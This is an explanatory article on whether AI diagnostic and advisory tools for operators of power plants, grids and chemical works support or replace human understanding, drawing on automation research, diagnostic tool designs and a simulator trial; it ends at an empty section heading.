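# Can AI tools support operators' understanding of complex systems without replacing it?

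## What does an operator need to understand, and where do AI tools come in?

An operator supervises a running technical system, such as a power station, electricity grid, chemical works, airliner or telephone network. For most of a shift, automatic controls hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets while the operator watches. When something goes wrong, the operator must work out the cause and intervene. Engineers call this supervisory control.

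*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a small simulation of such a job, supervising the life-support system of a space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, a master alarm lights up and a clock starts. The operator has to find the cause, choose the matching repair from a menu, and hold the affected subsystem steady by hand for the sixty seconds the repair takes. If the choice is wrong, the light stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand.

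An AI tool for operators is software that interprets a system's data by diagnosing, explaining, predicting or recommending, and leaves the decision to them. Its guidance is whatever it tells them about the system's state, the causes of that state, or what to do. Engineers were building such tools in the 1980s, and the tools spread quickly in 2026. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations that year, and that most accepted. Much of this AI is still document search. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the assistant offered to the whole fleet in August finds regulations, technical reports and records of past events, and its makers were still developing a version for troubleshooting. Larson's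 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also paying for tools to support grid operators in real time.

### The plant, its controls and the AI tool

"Understanding the system" can mean three different things, and a shutdown at a gas-fired power plant in October 2025 shows why it helps to distinguish them. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, replayed the event to test an assistant that the turbine maker GE Vernova has installed at two plants. The control software had commanded a valve that bleeds air from the compressor to move from 100 to 40, but the measured position stayed near 97. Protection logic compares the commanded and measured positions, and the mismatch led to a trip, an automatic emergency shutdown.

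The operator needs to understand both the physical system, including what the valve is for and what happens to the compressor if it sticks, and the automatic controls. The rule behind this trip has the form (A + D) × not-B × C. The positions must disagree now (A) or a latch must have stored an earlier disagreement (D), condition B must be false, and condition C must be true. A single turbine controller at the plant contains about 28,000 such blocks of logic, and no two plants have the same configuration.

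An operator who relies on the AI assistant also ought to know how it works. When asked what produces the trip signal, the assistant traces the control software backwards from that signal and passes the result to a language model, which puts it into words. It follows the logic back ten steps at most. It works from a copy of the control configuration, and engineers must rebuild that copy after every change. Fixed code retrieves the diagram of connections, which the language model cannot alter, but the model's prose may contain errors.

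Explaining one of these well does not explain the others. The assistant's trace lists conditions that could cause the trip, but the operator needs archived measurements to establish which of them did. Neither the trace nor the measurements explain why the valve failed to move. A mechanic might see why at a glance without knowing that a position mismatch shuts the turbine down. Someone who understands both the valve and the logic may still be unable to tell when the assistant's summary is wrong.

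Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can also hide a failure by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the situation is beyond control. For example, a level controller can keep a leaking tank looking full by opening the feed valve a little further every hour. The level alone won't reveal the leak, so the operator needs to understand the controller well enough to check the feed valve too.

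### Mental models and situation awareness

To know where to look in that way, an operator needs a mental model, a working picture of how the parts of the system affect one another. People use it to predict and to diagnose. In the bleed valve case, a position sensor frozen at 97 would have produced the same two numbers as a stuck valve. An operator with a decent mental model knows that a moving bleed valve changes how much air leaves the compressor, so other readings should shift too, and looks to see whether they did. This operator is checking the guidance, which means comparing it with evidence that does not come from the AI tool.

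Situation awareness concerns the present moment. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists the three levels in her definition: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. In the valve example, the operator perceives the readings of 40 and 97, comprehends that the valve has not moved as commanded, and expects a trip. Accurate numbers on a screen guarantee at most the first level, because an operator can read them without understanding what they mean or predicting what will happen next.

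The two depend on each other, since nobody can predict a machine's behaviour without some model of it, but they build up and fade at different speeds. Bainbridge wrote that during a shift, experienced operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw data. These take time to build up, so operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has not had that time, however well they know the plant in general.

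### Which parts of the work a machine can take over

Researchers commonly divide the operator's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. This division follows a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. A machine can take over all or part of any stage.

The nuclear assistant that searches for past events resembling the current one automates some of the gathering. The three aids that Manzey and colleagues built for the capsule simulation automated progressively more of the later stages. The simplest automated the analysis by giving a specific diagnosis along with the alarm, and the operator had to plan and carry out the response. The second also automated the choosing by listing suitable actions. The third also carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Software that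 acts without waiting for confirmation belongs with the automatic controls. Engineers at Purdue University came close to that when they adjusted a nuclear reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a test that Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes as the first in the United States.

The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four stages. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. An alarm that names the critical condition has a higher degree of automation than a master alarm that doesn't, and one that also proposes a response has a higher degree still.

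This scheme provides useful vocabulary but may not do much more. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years studying people and automation in realistic simulators of complex plants, write that human factors models have been of little use for predicting performance there. So the degree of automation describes what a tool does, but experiments are needed to find out how the tool affects the operator.

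### Bainbridge: the hardest work, and no practice for it

Bainbridge's paper, which is mainly about process plants, is the classic statement of the worry that automation erodes the understanding it depends on. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

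Operators need practice to keep the skills required to take over a process. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become like an inexperienced operator again, and if the process starts to swing, may struggle to tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because something has usually already gone wrong.

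Knowledge also depends on use. People recall more quickly what they use often, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a process develops only when people use that knowledge and see the results. They remember little from classroom teaching without practice. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported concern that the plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have.

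Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. More fundamentally, a person cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. At best, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if the operator is to monitor the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even where better methods exist.

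Bainbridge's brief discussion of computer advice is rather discouraging. Operators who follow it react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. In one study that Bainbridge cites, the system performed worse with computer aiding because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

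The paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of the studies it cites count against its argument. Pilots in a simulator planned more during an aircraft emergency when they had an autopilot, presumably because it freed them to think about other things. In abnormal weather, the same pilots planned less with the autopilot because it was dealing with the weather. Automation can therefore give an operator time to reason or remove the need to. More than forty years after Bainbridge's paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies its argument to AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for a user, and reports signs of fading skill and excessive trust there too. Much of that newer evidence comes from people who write, program or analyse, whose work does not continue by itself while they think.

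### Woods: the human as filter

Bainbridge wrote mostly about machines that control, but two years later David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, wrote about machines that advise. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he analysed an imaginary product of the expert-systems boom, a "machine expert" whose builders cared mainly that its answers should usually be right. The user starts the machine and supplies the data it asks for. The machine then produces a solution, perhaps with a justification on request, which the user accepts or overrides. The human becomes the link between the machine and the world, fetching data and filtering out bad answers.

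An operator who filters the machine's output remains responsible for the outcome and has the authority, in principle, to overrule the machine. In practice, the operator can only accept or reject what it offers, and may never override it if a mistaken override would have serious enough consequences. Other operators find grounds to reject everything. Woods notes that people who hand a case to a human specialist generally hand over responsibility and authority together. With a machine expert, the operator gives up much of the authority but keeps all of the responsibility. Researchers had already seen this problem with simpler decision aids, and Woods also cites a 1976 study of a steel strip mill.

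Can people do the filtering at all? Woods proposed treating it as a problem of signal detection, the psychologists' framework for telling a signal from noise. Performance then depends on two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell right guidance from wrong. The criterion is how much evidence it takes to make the operator reject. In the standard notation, sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of wrong guidance rejected) − z(share of right guidance rejected)

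where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along the normal curve.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a tool gives 100 diagnoses, 10 of them wrong. An operator who rejects 50% of the wrong diagnoses and 16% of the right ones catches 5 errors but also rejects about 14 good diagnoses, which gives a d′ of about 1. After a frightening incident, the same operator becomes suspicious and rejects 84% of the wrong diagnoses and 50% of the right ones. The operator then catches about 8 errors but rejects 45 good diagnoses. The criterion has moved, but d′ is still about 1. To catch those 8 errors while still rejecting only 14 good diagnoses, the operator would have to be better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.

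Warnings, blame, slogans about vigilance, and the bind between responsibility and authority mostly act on the criterion. Appropriate reliance, which means following guidance when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, requires sensitivity. That sensitivity probably has to come from knowledge of the plant, knowledge of the tool's weak spots, and evidence to compare. Woods wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, or how much expertise it takes. One common failure was later named automation bias, the tendency to follow automated guidance instead of fully examining the evidence oneself. Regular use of the machine may also wear away the expertise needed to filter its solutions.

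Woods quotes a complaint about chip-design software that illustrates the problem. The program lays out nearly the whole circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer then has to think through the entire layout from the beginning, because they don't know why the program put anything where it did.

Woods proposed instead a tool that informs the operator's reasoning but leaves the conclusion to the operator. Some of the support for this came from studies of a university computing service. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser asked for some facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the one the visitor had. In the better ones, the adviser and visitor worked out together what the problem was. On this view, a good adviser can answer questions about what an action would do, what produces a given effect, and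 what the side effects would be. In software, this might mean a warning that a plan lacks a precondition, or a display that shows the operator the relevant relationships directly.

A help desk differs considerably from a control room, and Woods had no data showing that informative tools preserve skill. Bainbridge had already suggested that a display so clear that it needs no thought might teach the operator very little about the process, because people remember information better the more they have had to work on its meaning. The GE Vernova assistant raises this concern. It identifies what produces a signal, which is one of the questions on Woods's list, and leaves people to judge the event. It also spares them the tracing, which could take a senior engineer hours. That work was tedious, but it may have been how the engineer learned the logic. Fu and Gabriel report no measurements of what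 users know after working with the assistant.

### A test for support and replacement

We can judge whether a tool supports an operator's understanding or replaces it by checking whether the operator, after using the tool, can predict, diagnose and notice errors without it. The form of the tool's output is not enough to tell, because a bare diagnosis might prompt a curious operator to look into the cause, and a detailed explanation might go unread.

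Predicting means saying what the system will do next, or what it would do if someone closed a particular valve. Diagnosing means working out a cause from readings. By Bainbridge's argument, both are essential because an operator needs them to take over. Noticing error, which comes from Woods, means recognising that the tool's guidance is wrong while the tool is still running and its guidance still sounds confident, so "without it" here means using evidence from other sources.

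To test whether a tool supports understanding, researchers have to compare its users with operators who did the same work unaided, or with the same users' earlier performance. If users solve more faults than this baseline with the tool on, and later do at least as well as the baseline with it off, the tool has supported their understanding. If they solve more with it on but fewer with it off, it has replaced understanding that they now lack. Speed and accuracy with the tool on cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can operators' own sense that they understand. A result for one thing operators need to understand also does not carry over to the others. An operator might learn a great deal about a turbine's control logic from an assistant and still be a poor judge of when the assistant is wrong.

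## How does an AI tool work out what a machine is doing?

An operator who wants to catch an AI tool's mistakes needs a rough idea of where its guidance comes from. Sensor readings go through several steps before they become text on a screen, and each step can introduce an error. A broken sensor can send a false reading, a poor model of the plant can produce a wrong diagnosis from accurate readings, and a language model can misreport a correct diagnosis. The steps are easiest to follow in a tool without a language model.

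### Diagnosis from a model of the plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of this sort, built for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The tool's guidance appears in a box on a support screen, next to the alarm list and the written procedures. Two of the three faults prepared for the simulation involve a tank in which a flow of nitrogen maintains the right pressure. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure drops and the tank may implode.

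The core of the tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. The team filled in many of these tables from physics. For the tank pressure they used the gas law:

P = (Mg × 8.314 × 1000 × 298) / (28 × Vg)

where Mg is the mass of gas in kilograms and Vg its volume in cubic metres. The network works with ranges rather than exact values, so the team drew 25 values from each range of mass and volume, put them through the formula, and worked out how often the result landed in each range of pressure.

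Any such model leaves things out, and this one leaves out changes in temperature. The 298 in the formula is a fixed temperature in kelvin, about 25 °C. By the same formula, warming the gas by 4 degrees would raise the pressure by nearly 1,400 pascals, the full width of the range that the tool treats as safe. The tool would attribute such a rise to some other cause. An operator could check the tank's temperature, but would have little reason to without knowing that the tool ignores it.

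To detect a fault, the tool looks for readings and settings that don't fit together. It calculates a measure of conflict:

conf = ln [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

where e₁ to eₙ are the readings and settings. The top of the fraction is how probable the combination would be if they had nothing to do with each other. The bottom is how probable the combination is according to the network. In a healthy plant the readings usually support each other, so the bottom is larger and conf is negative. When conf is positive, the combination is rarer than it would be by coincidence, and the tool flags a conflict.

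In an invented example, the automatic nitrogen control is on 95% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 4.75% of the time. But the automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so the network gives the combination a probability of only 0.5%. Then conf = ln(0.0475 / 0.005) = ln 9.5 = 2.25, which counts as a conflict.

The tool next tests whether a fault would explain the conflict. Say a control valve failure has a probability of 0.4% before anyone looks at the readings, and the probability of the failure and both readings occurring together is 0.38%. With the fault included, conf = ln(0.0475 × 0.004 / 0.0038) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. The conflict has gone, so the tool reports a control valve failure. Some doubt should remain, because on these figures the probability of the fault given the readings is 0.0038 / 0.005, or 76%. About one time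 in four, the cause is something else.

The tool can explain a conflict only with faults that its builders included in the network. For the tank, Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe two such faults, a failure of the flow control and a failure of the primary nitrogen supply. A flow meter stuck at a low value would produce the same conflict, but the tool would presumably attribute it to the control valve. The operator could rule out a stuck meter by checking that the tank pressure is falling, as it must if the nitrogen has really stopped.

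The two listed faults are also hard to tell apart at first, because both cause a low flow with the automatic control on. In the second scenario the primary supply has failed, but the tool first diagnoses a fault in the control valve. Ten seconds later it re-evaluates, finds that the flow still doesn't match its set point, and changes the diagnosis to the primary supply. An operator who read only the first message would have the wrong fault in mind, but could test that diagnosis without waiting for the second by switching the control to manual and asking for more nitrogen. If the flow didn't change, that would be good evidence against the first diagnosis.

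Once it has a diagnosis, the tool forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. It calculates the pressure a minute ahead, then uses that result to calculate the next minute's, so an early error carries forward. The forecast assumes that the operator makes the right decision at every step. If the operator does something else, the pressure may differ from the forecast even if the model is sound.

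The tool assigns a cost to each possible outcome, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion, and recommends the options with the best expected result. In the first scenario, where only the automatic control has failed, it recommends switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which the team trained by trial and error to keep the process close to its targets, then picks an exact value of 5.6. It is hard to explain why the program picks 5.6 rather than 5, so the tool uses the value only if it lies within the recommended range. Otherwise, it shows the operator the range.

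Building all this takes a lot of work. For the third scenario, a fault in the heat recovery section, the team considered it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for that scenario alone. If the tool's first advice doesn't solve the problem, it recommends calling the supervisor.

### Putting a diagnosis into words

An operator can't ask a Bayesian network a question in plain English. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, tried to solve this by attaching GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program used at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. PRO-AID makes the diagnosis and GPT-4 explains it, which is still a sensible arrangement even though GPT-4 is now an old model.

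PRO-AID uses equations that must hold when the equipment is healthy, such as the conservation of energy. The difference between the two sides of an equation is called a residual, and it should be close to zero. In an invented example, a hot stream in a heat exchanger warms an equal cold stream. If the hot stream cools from 300 °C to 200 °C, the cold stream should warm by about 100 degrees. If the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot stream appears to lose only 90 degrees, and the residual is 10. One residual can't show which thermometer is wrong, but each fault disturbs a different set of residuals, so PRO-AID infers the fault from which residuals are disturbed.

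Dave and colleagues tested the combination on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. The facility's operators added 10 °C to the output of thermocouple TC 117, at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals had moved far enough from zero to rule out ordinary noise, and their pattern matched a fault in TC 117. GPT-4 reported the fault correctly and listed the sensors behind each residual.

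An operator can use that list to redo part of the reasoning. TC 117 appears in all five residuals. The other three thermocouples are each missing from one of them, where PRO-AID used a calculated temperature instead, so a fault in any of those three should have left one residual undisturbed. But a flow meter also appears in all five. To rule it out, the operator would need to know which other residuals a flow meter fault would have disturbed. When the researchers asked GPT-4 why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, it answered that they would have triggered a different set of residuals, but it didn't list those residuals.

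GPT-4 concluded that TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, was operating normally, even though it reported that the average was rising, the readings were becoming less consistent, and one measure had changed direction after the 11th data point. Dave and colleagues count this as a correct answer, and the conclusion was correct. But GPT-4 had treated a rising average and a wider spread after the 11th point as signs of a fault in TC 117. Its stated reasons don't support its conclusion about TC 119, which PRO-AID's diagnosis may have influenced. A model's stated reasons may not match its real ones, which is a wider problem, but here the operator could avoid it by looking at the plotted readings.

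Later work has given the language model a larger role. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), it interprets the user's question and calls a diagnostic program when the question needs one. The framework performed well on 60 questions about a nuclear system. It also automates much of the work of building the diagnostic model. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) has the same goal, and uses language models to extract a system's structure from its engineering documents. This could remove the obstacle that Mietkiewicz and colleagues met in their third scenario. It also creates a new source of error, since a misread manual would affect every diagnosis that depends on it. The operator's best check may be to compare the diagnostic model with the plant's drawings.

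### Language models that work from live data

In some tools, the language model interprets the data itself, without a separate diagnostic engine. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experimental rig whose software adds current sensor data to each question before passing it to GPT-4o. One sample question is whether it is safe to increase reactor power. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) tested language models on diagnosis from sensor data and found that they were promising, but that important problems must be solved before they can reason robustly in real time.

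*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the maintenance of industrial machines. It combines a language model with software that supplies evidence and checks the model's answers. One program condenses each machine's readings over a period, such as 24 hours, into averages, extremes and trends, and stores this summary under an identifier. The system also has a map of 63 ways that equipment can fail, which links each failure to the sensors that would show it and to its remedies. The language model receives the relevant records and is told to use only those and to cite them. A checking program then compares the answer with the records and sends doubtful answers to a person.

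The tool uses a statistical risk model to answer questions about what an action would achieve. The model estimates the probability of failure from the machine's current data, then changes one value, such as the hours since the last service, and estimates it again. The difference is the predicted effect of the action. This prediction can be misleading. If technicians mostly service machines that are already in trouble, recently serviced machines may show a higher risk of failure in the records, and the model could wrongly predict that servicing is harmful. Shyalika and colleagues acknowledge that the model's predictions are not proven causal effects. They also note that analysing data over fixed periods may miss slow deterioration, which an operator could look for in a longer trend.

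Ten experts rated answers to 22 questions without knowing which system had produced them. They found severe overclaims, meaning statements that went far beyond the evidence, in 28% of the responses from a language model alone and 2% of those from the full system. The comparison favors the full system, because the language model alone apparently had no access to the machine's records. The sample is also small. One answer out of 22 is more than 4%, so the 2% must refer to individual ratings.

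The automatic tests need similar care, because they counted an answer about the direction of an action's effect as right if it matched the risk model's calculation, and only the full system could consult that model. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, accuracy rose from 45% to 88%. This shows that the language model passes on the calculation fairly reliably, but not that the calculation is right. Even in the full system, the evidence supported only about two thirds of the individual claims in GPT-4o-mini's explanations and about three quarters of those in Claude Sonnet 4's. Newer models would probably do better. All of these tests used stored data, and a live trial was still being planned.

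*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype with stricter controls on numbers. It answers questions about the Greek transmission grid using a digital twin, a computer model that takes in grid measurements. The language model chooses one of nine approved tools and fills in details such as the hour, and conventional software does the calculation. The language model may refer to a result only by a label such as F1, which a fixed program replaces with the value, unit and time. If the language model writes a number itself, the program withholds the answer and shows a summary of the calculated results. Without these controls, only 39.2% of the same model's answers contained numbers that the calculations supported.

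An answer can contain a correctly copied number from the wrong calculation. The language model chose the right tool and inputs 96.5% of the time, and the answer ends with a line stating both, so an operator who asked about six in the evening can see if the calculation was for six in the morning. The language model also writes the sentences around the numbers, so the loading of a line may be an exact result, while the remark that it leaves a comfortable margin is the model's interpretation.

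The digital twin is also a simplification. It divides the measured national load equally among 20 points on the network, and each type of generation equally among the generators of that type. Real demand is much less even. The calculated flow on a line may therefore differ considerably from the real flow, even if the software reports the calculation accurately. Operators can check the calculated flow against that line's meter.

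### What operators have today

The tools in daily use are mostly narrower than these prototypes. Koster's (2025) thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, written at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision tools deployed in a grid control room. GridOptions recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, such as changing how lines connect at a substation. The recommendations go only from tool to operator, and Koster argues that decisions under uncertainty need an exchange between the two. The GE Vernova turbine assistant is also in service.

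Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without a record of those steps, an operator who doubts the AI's guidance can check it against the plant but can't find the step that went wrong.

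Language models that advise grid operators in real time are largely at the research stage. The report *eGridGPT*, from the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, presented the first research on using them in a grid control room. The model would analyse procedures, suggest actions and test them on a digital twin. Choi (2026), who leads the engineering, reports in *Control Room of the Future* that by June 2026 the project had produced an alarm dashboard that runs on local computers. Choi still lists serious obstacles: confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of AI training, security rules keep utilities off the cloud, and extreme events may be unlike anything in the AI's training data.

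Argonne National Laboratory has a similar system, GridMind, in which language models call established analysis software. Mylonas and colleagues note that it has run on standard test networks, not on operational measurements. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that writes proposed actions in a fixed format so that existing software can check whether they are feasible before anyone carries them out. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced in July that it would work with Amazon to evaluate tools for grid emergencies, so evidence from that project is still to come.

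Nuclear plants are more restrictive. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, explains that US quality assurance rules require thorough testing and full traceability of a safety system's logic, which has largely confined AI to non-safety roles. Most US plants have adopted document search, which fits this pattern. Tools that guide operators through procedures exist as research designs such as *NuHF Claw* (2026), which would check each recommendation for safety, taking into account an estimate of the operator's mental state.

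### Four kinds of statement

A tool's guidance consists of readings, inferences, predictions and recommendations, whatever the tool's design. The nitrogen supply failure at the formaldehyde plant provides an example of each.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it depends on | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The nitrogen flow is nearly zero. | A sensor and its connection | A second instrument, or another quantity that must change too, such as tank pressure |
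| Inference | The primary nitrogen supply has failed. | Readings, a model of the plant and a list of possible faults | Readings that would differ under another fault, or the response to a test action |
| Prediction | The pressure will leave the safe range within ten minutes. | The inference, and assumptions about what people will do | The current trend, and how well the last few forecasts turned out |
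| Recommendation | Switch to the backup supply and slow the pump. | The prediction, the available options and the cost of each outcome | All of the above, plus whether the action is possible and the costs are reasonable |

Readings are usually the quickest to check, and simple arithmetic on them is nearly as quick. A sample answer on eGridGPT slides from NREL (2025), the same laboratory under its former name, states that a transmission path "can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW" and has a rating of 3,675 MW. An operator would notice that 1,224 is less than 2,453, so "to" must mean "by". Subtracting 2,453 from 3,675 gives 1,222, which is 2 MW less than the stated increase. The discrepancy may be harmless, but it shouldn't be there. The subtraction can't show whether the path can safely carry its full rating today, because that depends on the rest of the network.

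Inferences take more knowledge to check, since the operator has to think of another cause and work out what it would look like. Predictions are hard to check because the conclusive evidence arrives too late. A forecast that the tank will lose pressure in ten minutes is useful only if the operator acts before then, but acting changes the outcome, so the operator never finds out whether the forecast was right.

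A recommendation can be wrong even if the diagnosis and predictions behind it are right. Suppose that running a pump at full power carries a 2% risk of an accident, that the tool's builders put the cost of an accident at $1 million, and that slowing the pump removes the risk but loses $15,000 of production. The expected loss from running at full power is $20,000, so the tool recommends slowing the pump. If the builders had put the cost at $500,000, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the tool would recommend staying at full power. No instrument can show which cost is right. An operator who disagrees with the advice may accept the diagnosis but dispute the builders' priorities.

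Plain language makes it easy to combine different kinds of claims in one statement. If a language model replies that it is safe to increase reactor power, its answer includes a claim about present temperatures, a judgement that the cooling system is healthy, a forecast of what will happen at higher power, and a view on how much risk is acceptable. The operator has to separate these before checking any of them, which requires understanding the reactor.

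## Do operators understand less when a tool diagnoses and advises?

An operator who lets a tool make the diagnosis may end up knowing less about the plant, or may use the time saved to think harder about it. Simulator experiments give some evidence of which happens, but the results depend a good deal on how the experimenters measured understanding.

### Measuring what an operator understands

The cheapest method is to have operators rate themselves. For the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, they fill in a questionnaire after each scenario. They rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available for it, and how well they understood it, which covers the amount and quality of their information and how familiar the situation seemed. The score is

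SART = U − (D − S)

where U is the total of the ratings for understanding, D the total for demand and S the total for the supply of attention.

Self-ratings can miss a loss of understanding because people can't account for what they failed to notice. In an invented example, two operators face a leaking tank and a faulty sensor. The first notices both problems and rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 18, for a score of 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. The second overlooks the sensor fault, so the situation seems simpler. This operator rates demand at 8 and everything else the same, and appears more aware with a score of 25. A tool's confident diagnosis might raise self-ratings in a similar way by making an unclear situation seem settled.

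Experimenters can instead ask questions that have better and worse answers. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask them while the simulation runs and the displays are visible. They might ask why an alarm has gone off, and a good answer shows that the operator knows the reason or can quickly find it. The questions also interrupt the work. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants in the formaldehyde-plant trial considered them intrusive, especially when short of time or facing many alarms.

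SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, is Endsley's method. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks operators about the plant, such as whether the tank pressure is rising and what it will be in five minutes, then checks their answers against the simulator's records. Operators can't look anything up, so their answers show what they have in mind at that moment. SAGAT can underrate operators who haven't memorised a pressure because they can normally read it on the screen.

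The most direct way to test whether a tool supports understanding or replaces it is to remove the tool, or have it give wrong guidance, and record whether operators can still find the fault and control the plant. However, the result also depends on manual skill, since an operator may know what is wrong and still make the process swing above and below its target. The test also surprises operators only once, because after seeing a tool fail, they watch it more closely than they would at work.

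### The formaldehyde-plant trial

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool on 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. 23 worked without the tool and 25 with it. Both groups could consult written procedures on the screen, so the group without the tool still had some help. After about an hour of training, each participant handled the three faults the team had built the tool for, in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes: the loss of the automatic nitrogen control (scenario 1), the loss of the primary nitrogen supply (scenario 2) and the heat recovery fault, which nobody could repair from the control room (scenario 3).

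Reaction time is how long participants took to make the first control action, typically switching the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual. Response time is how long they took to make the main correction, such as setting the nitrogen flow to the right value. The table shows averages in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets, for the 21 people in each group whose performance the team analysed. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

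| Scenario | Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaction time | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.005 |
| 1 | Response time | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| 2 | Reaction time | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.005 |
| 2 | Response time | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.005 |
| 3 | Reaction time | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |
| 3 | Response time | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | 0.08 |

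The tool clearly made people faster at the first step in scenarios 1 and 2. In scenario 3 they were faster on average, but the difference was not significant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the task's complexity made behaviour vary widely within each group. The tool also offered less help in that scenario. After its first suggestion failed, it could only recommend calling the supervisor and help with the reactor's temperature. The supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, but according to Amazu and colleagues, none did.

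In scenario 1, the standard deviation of reaction times with the tool is larger than the average, with some people reacting almost at once and others taking several minutes. One reason may be that many participants who had the tool preferred the written procedures, and several didn't notice its suggestions at first. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the tool. Amazu and colleagues put this down to misunderstanding, since the tool and the procedures largely gave the same information. Someone who knew the plant well might have recognised the same remedy in two forms. The averages therefore compare people who had the tool, whether or not they followed it, with people who didn't have it, so they may understate how much time it saved those who followed it.

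A participant could take the first step quickly without knowing what had failed. In scenario 2, the remedy for the tool's mistaken first diagnosis is also to switch to manual, so someone who believed that diagnosis could still record a fast reaction time. Response time is better evidence that participants dealt with the actual problem, and in scenario 2 it was less than half as long with the tool as without it.

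The faster reactions may not have changed the outcome much. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reanalysed data from 47 participants and found that final outcomes, such as the plant being safe, shut down or overheated, were nearly the same for the two groups. The tool's users recovered the plant sooner, which could matter a great deal in a real emergency, but in these scenarios the others mostly caught up.

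### Did the tool's users understand less?

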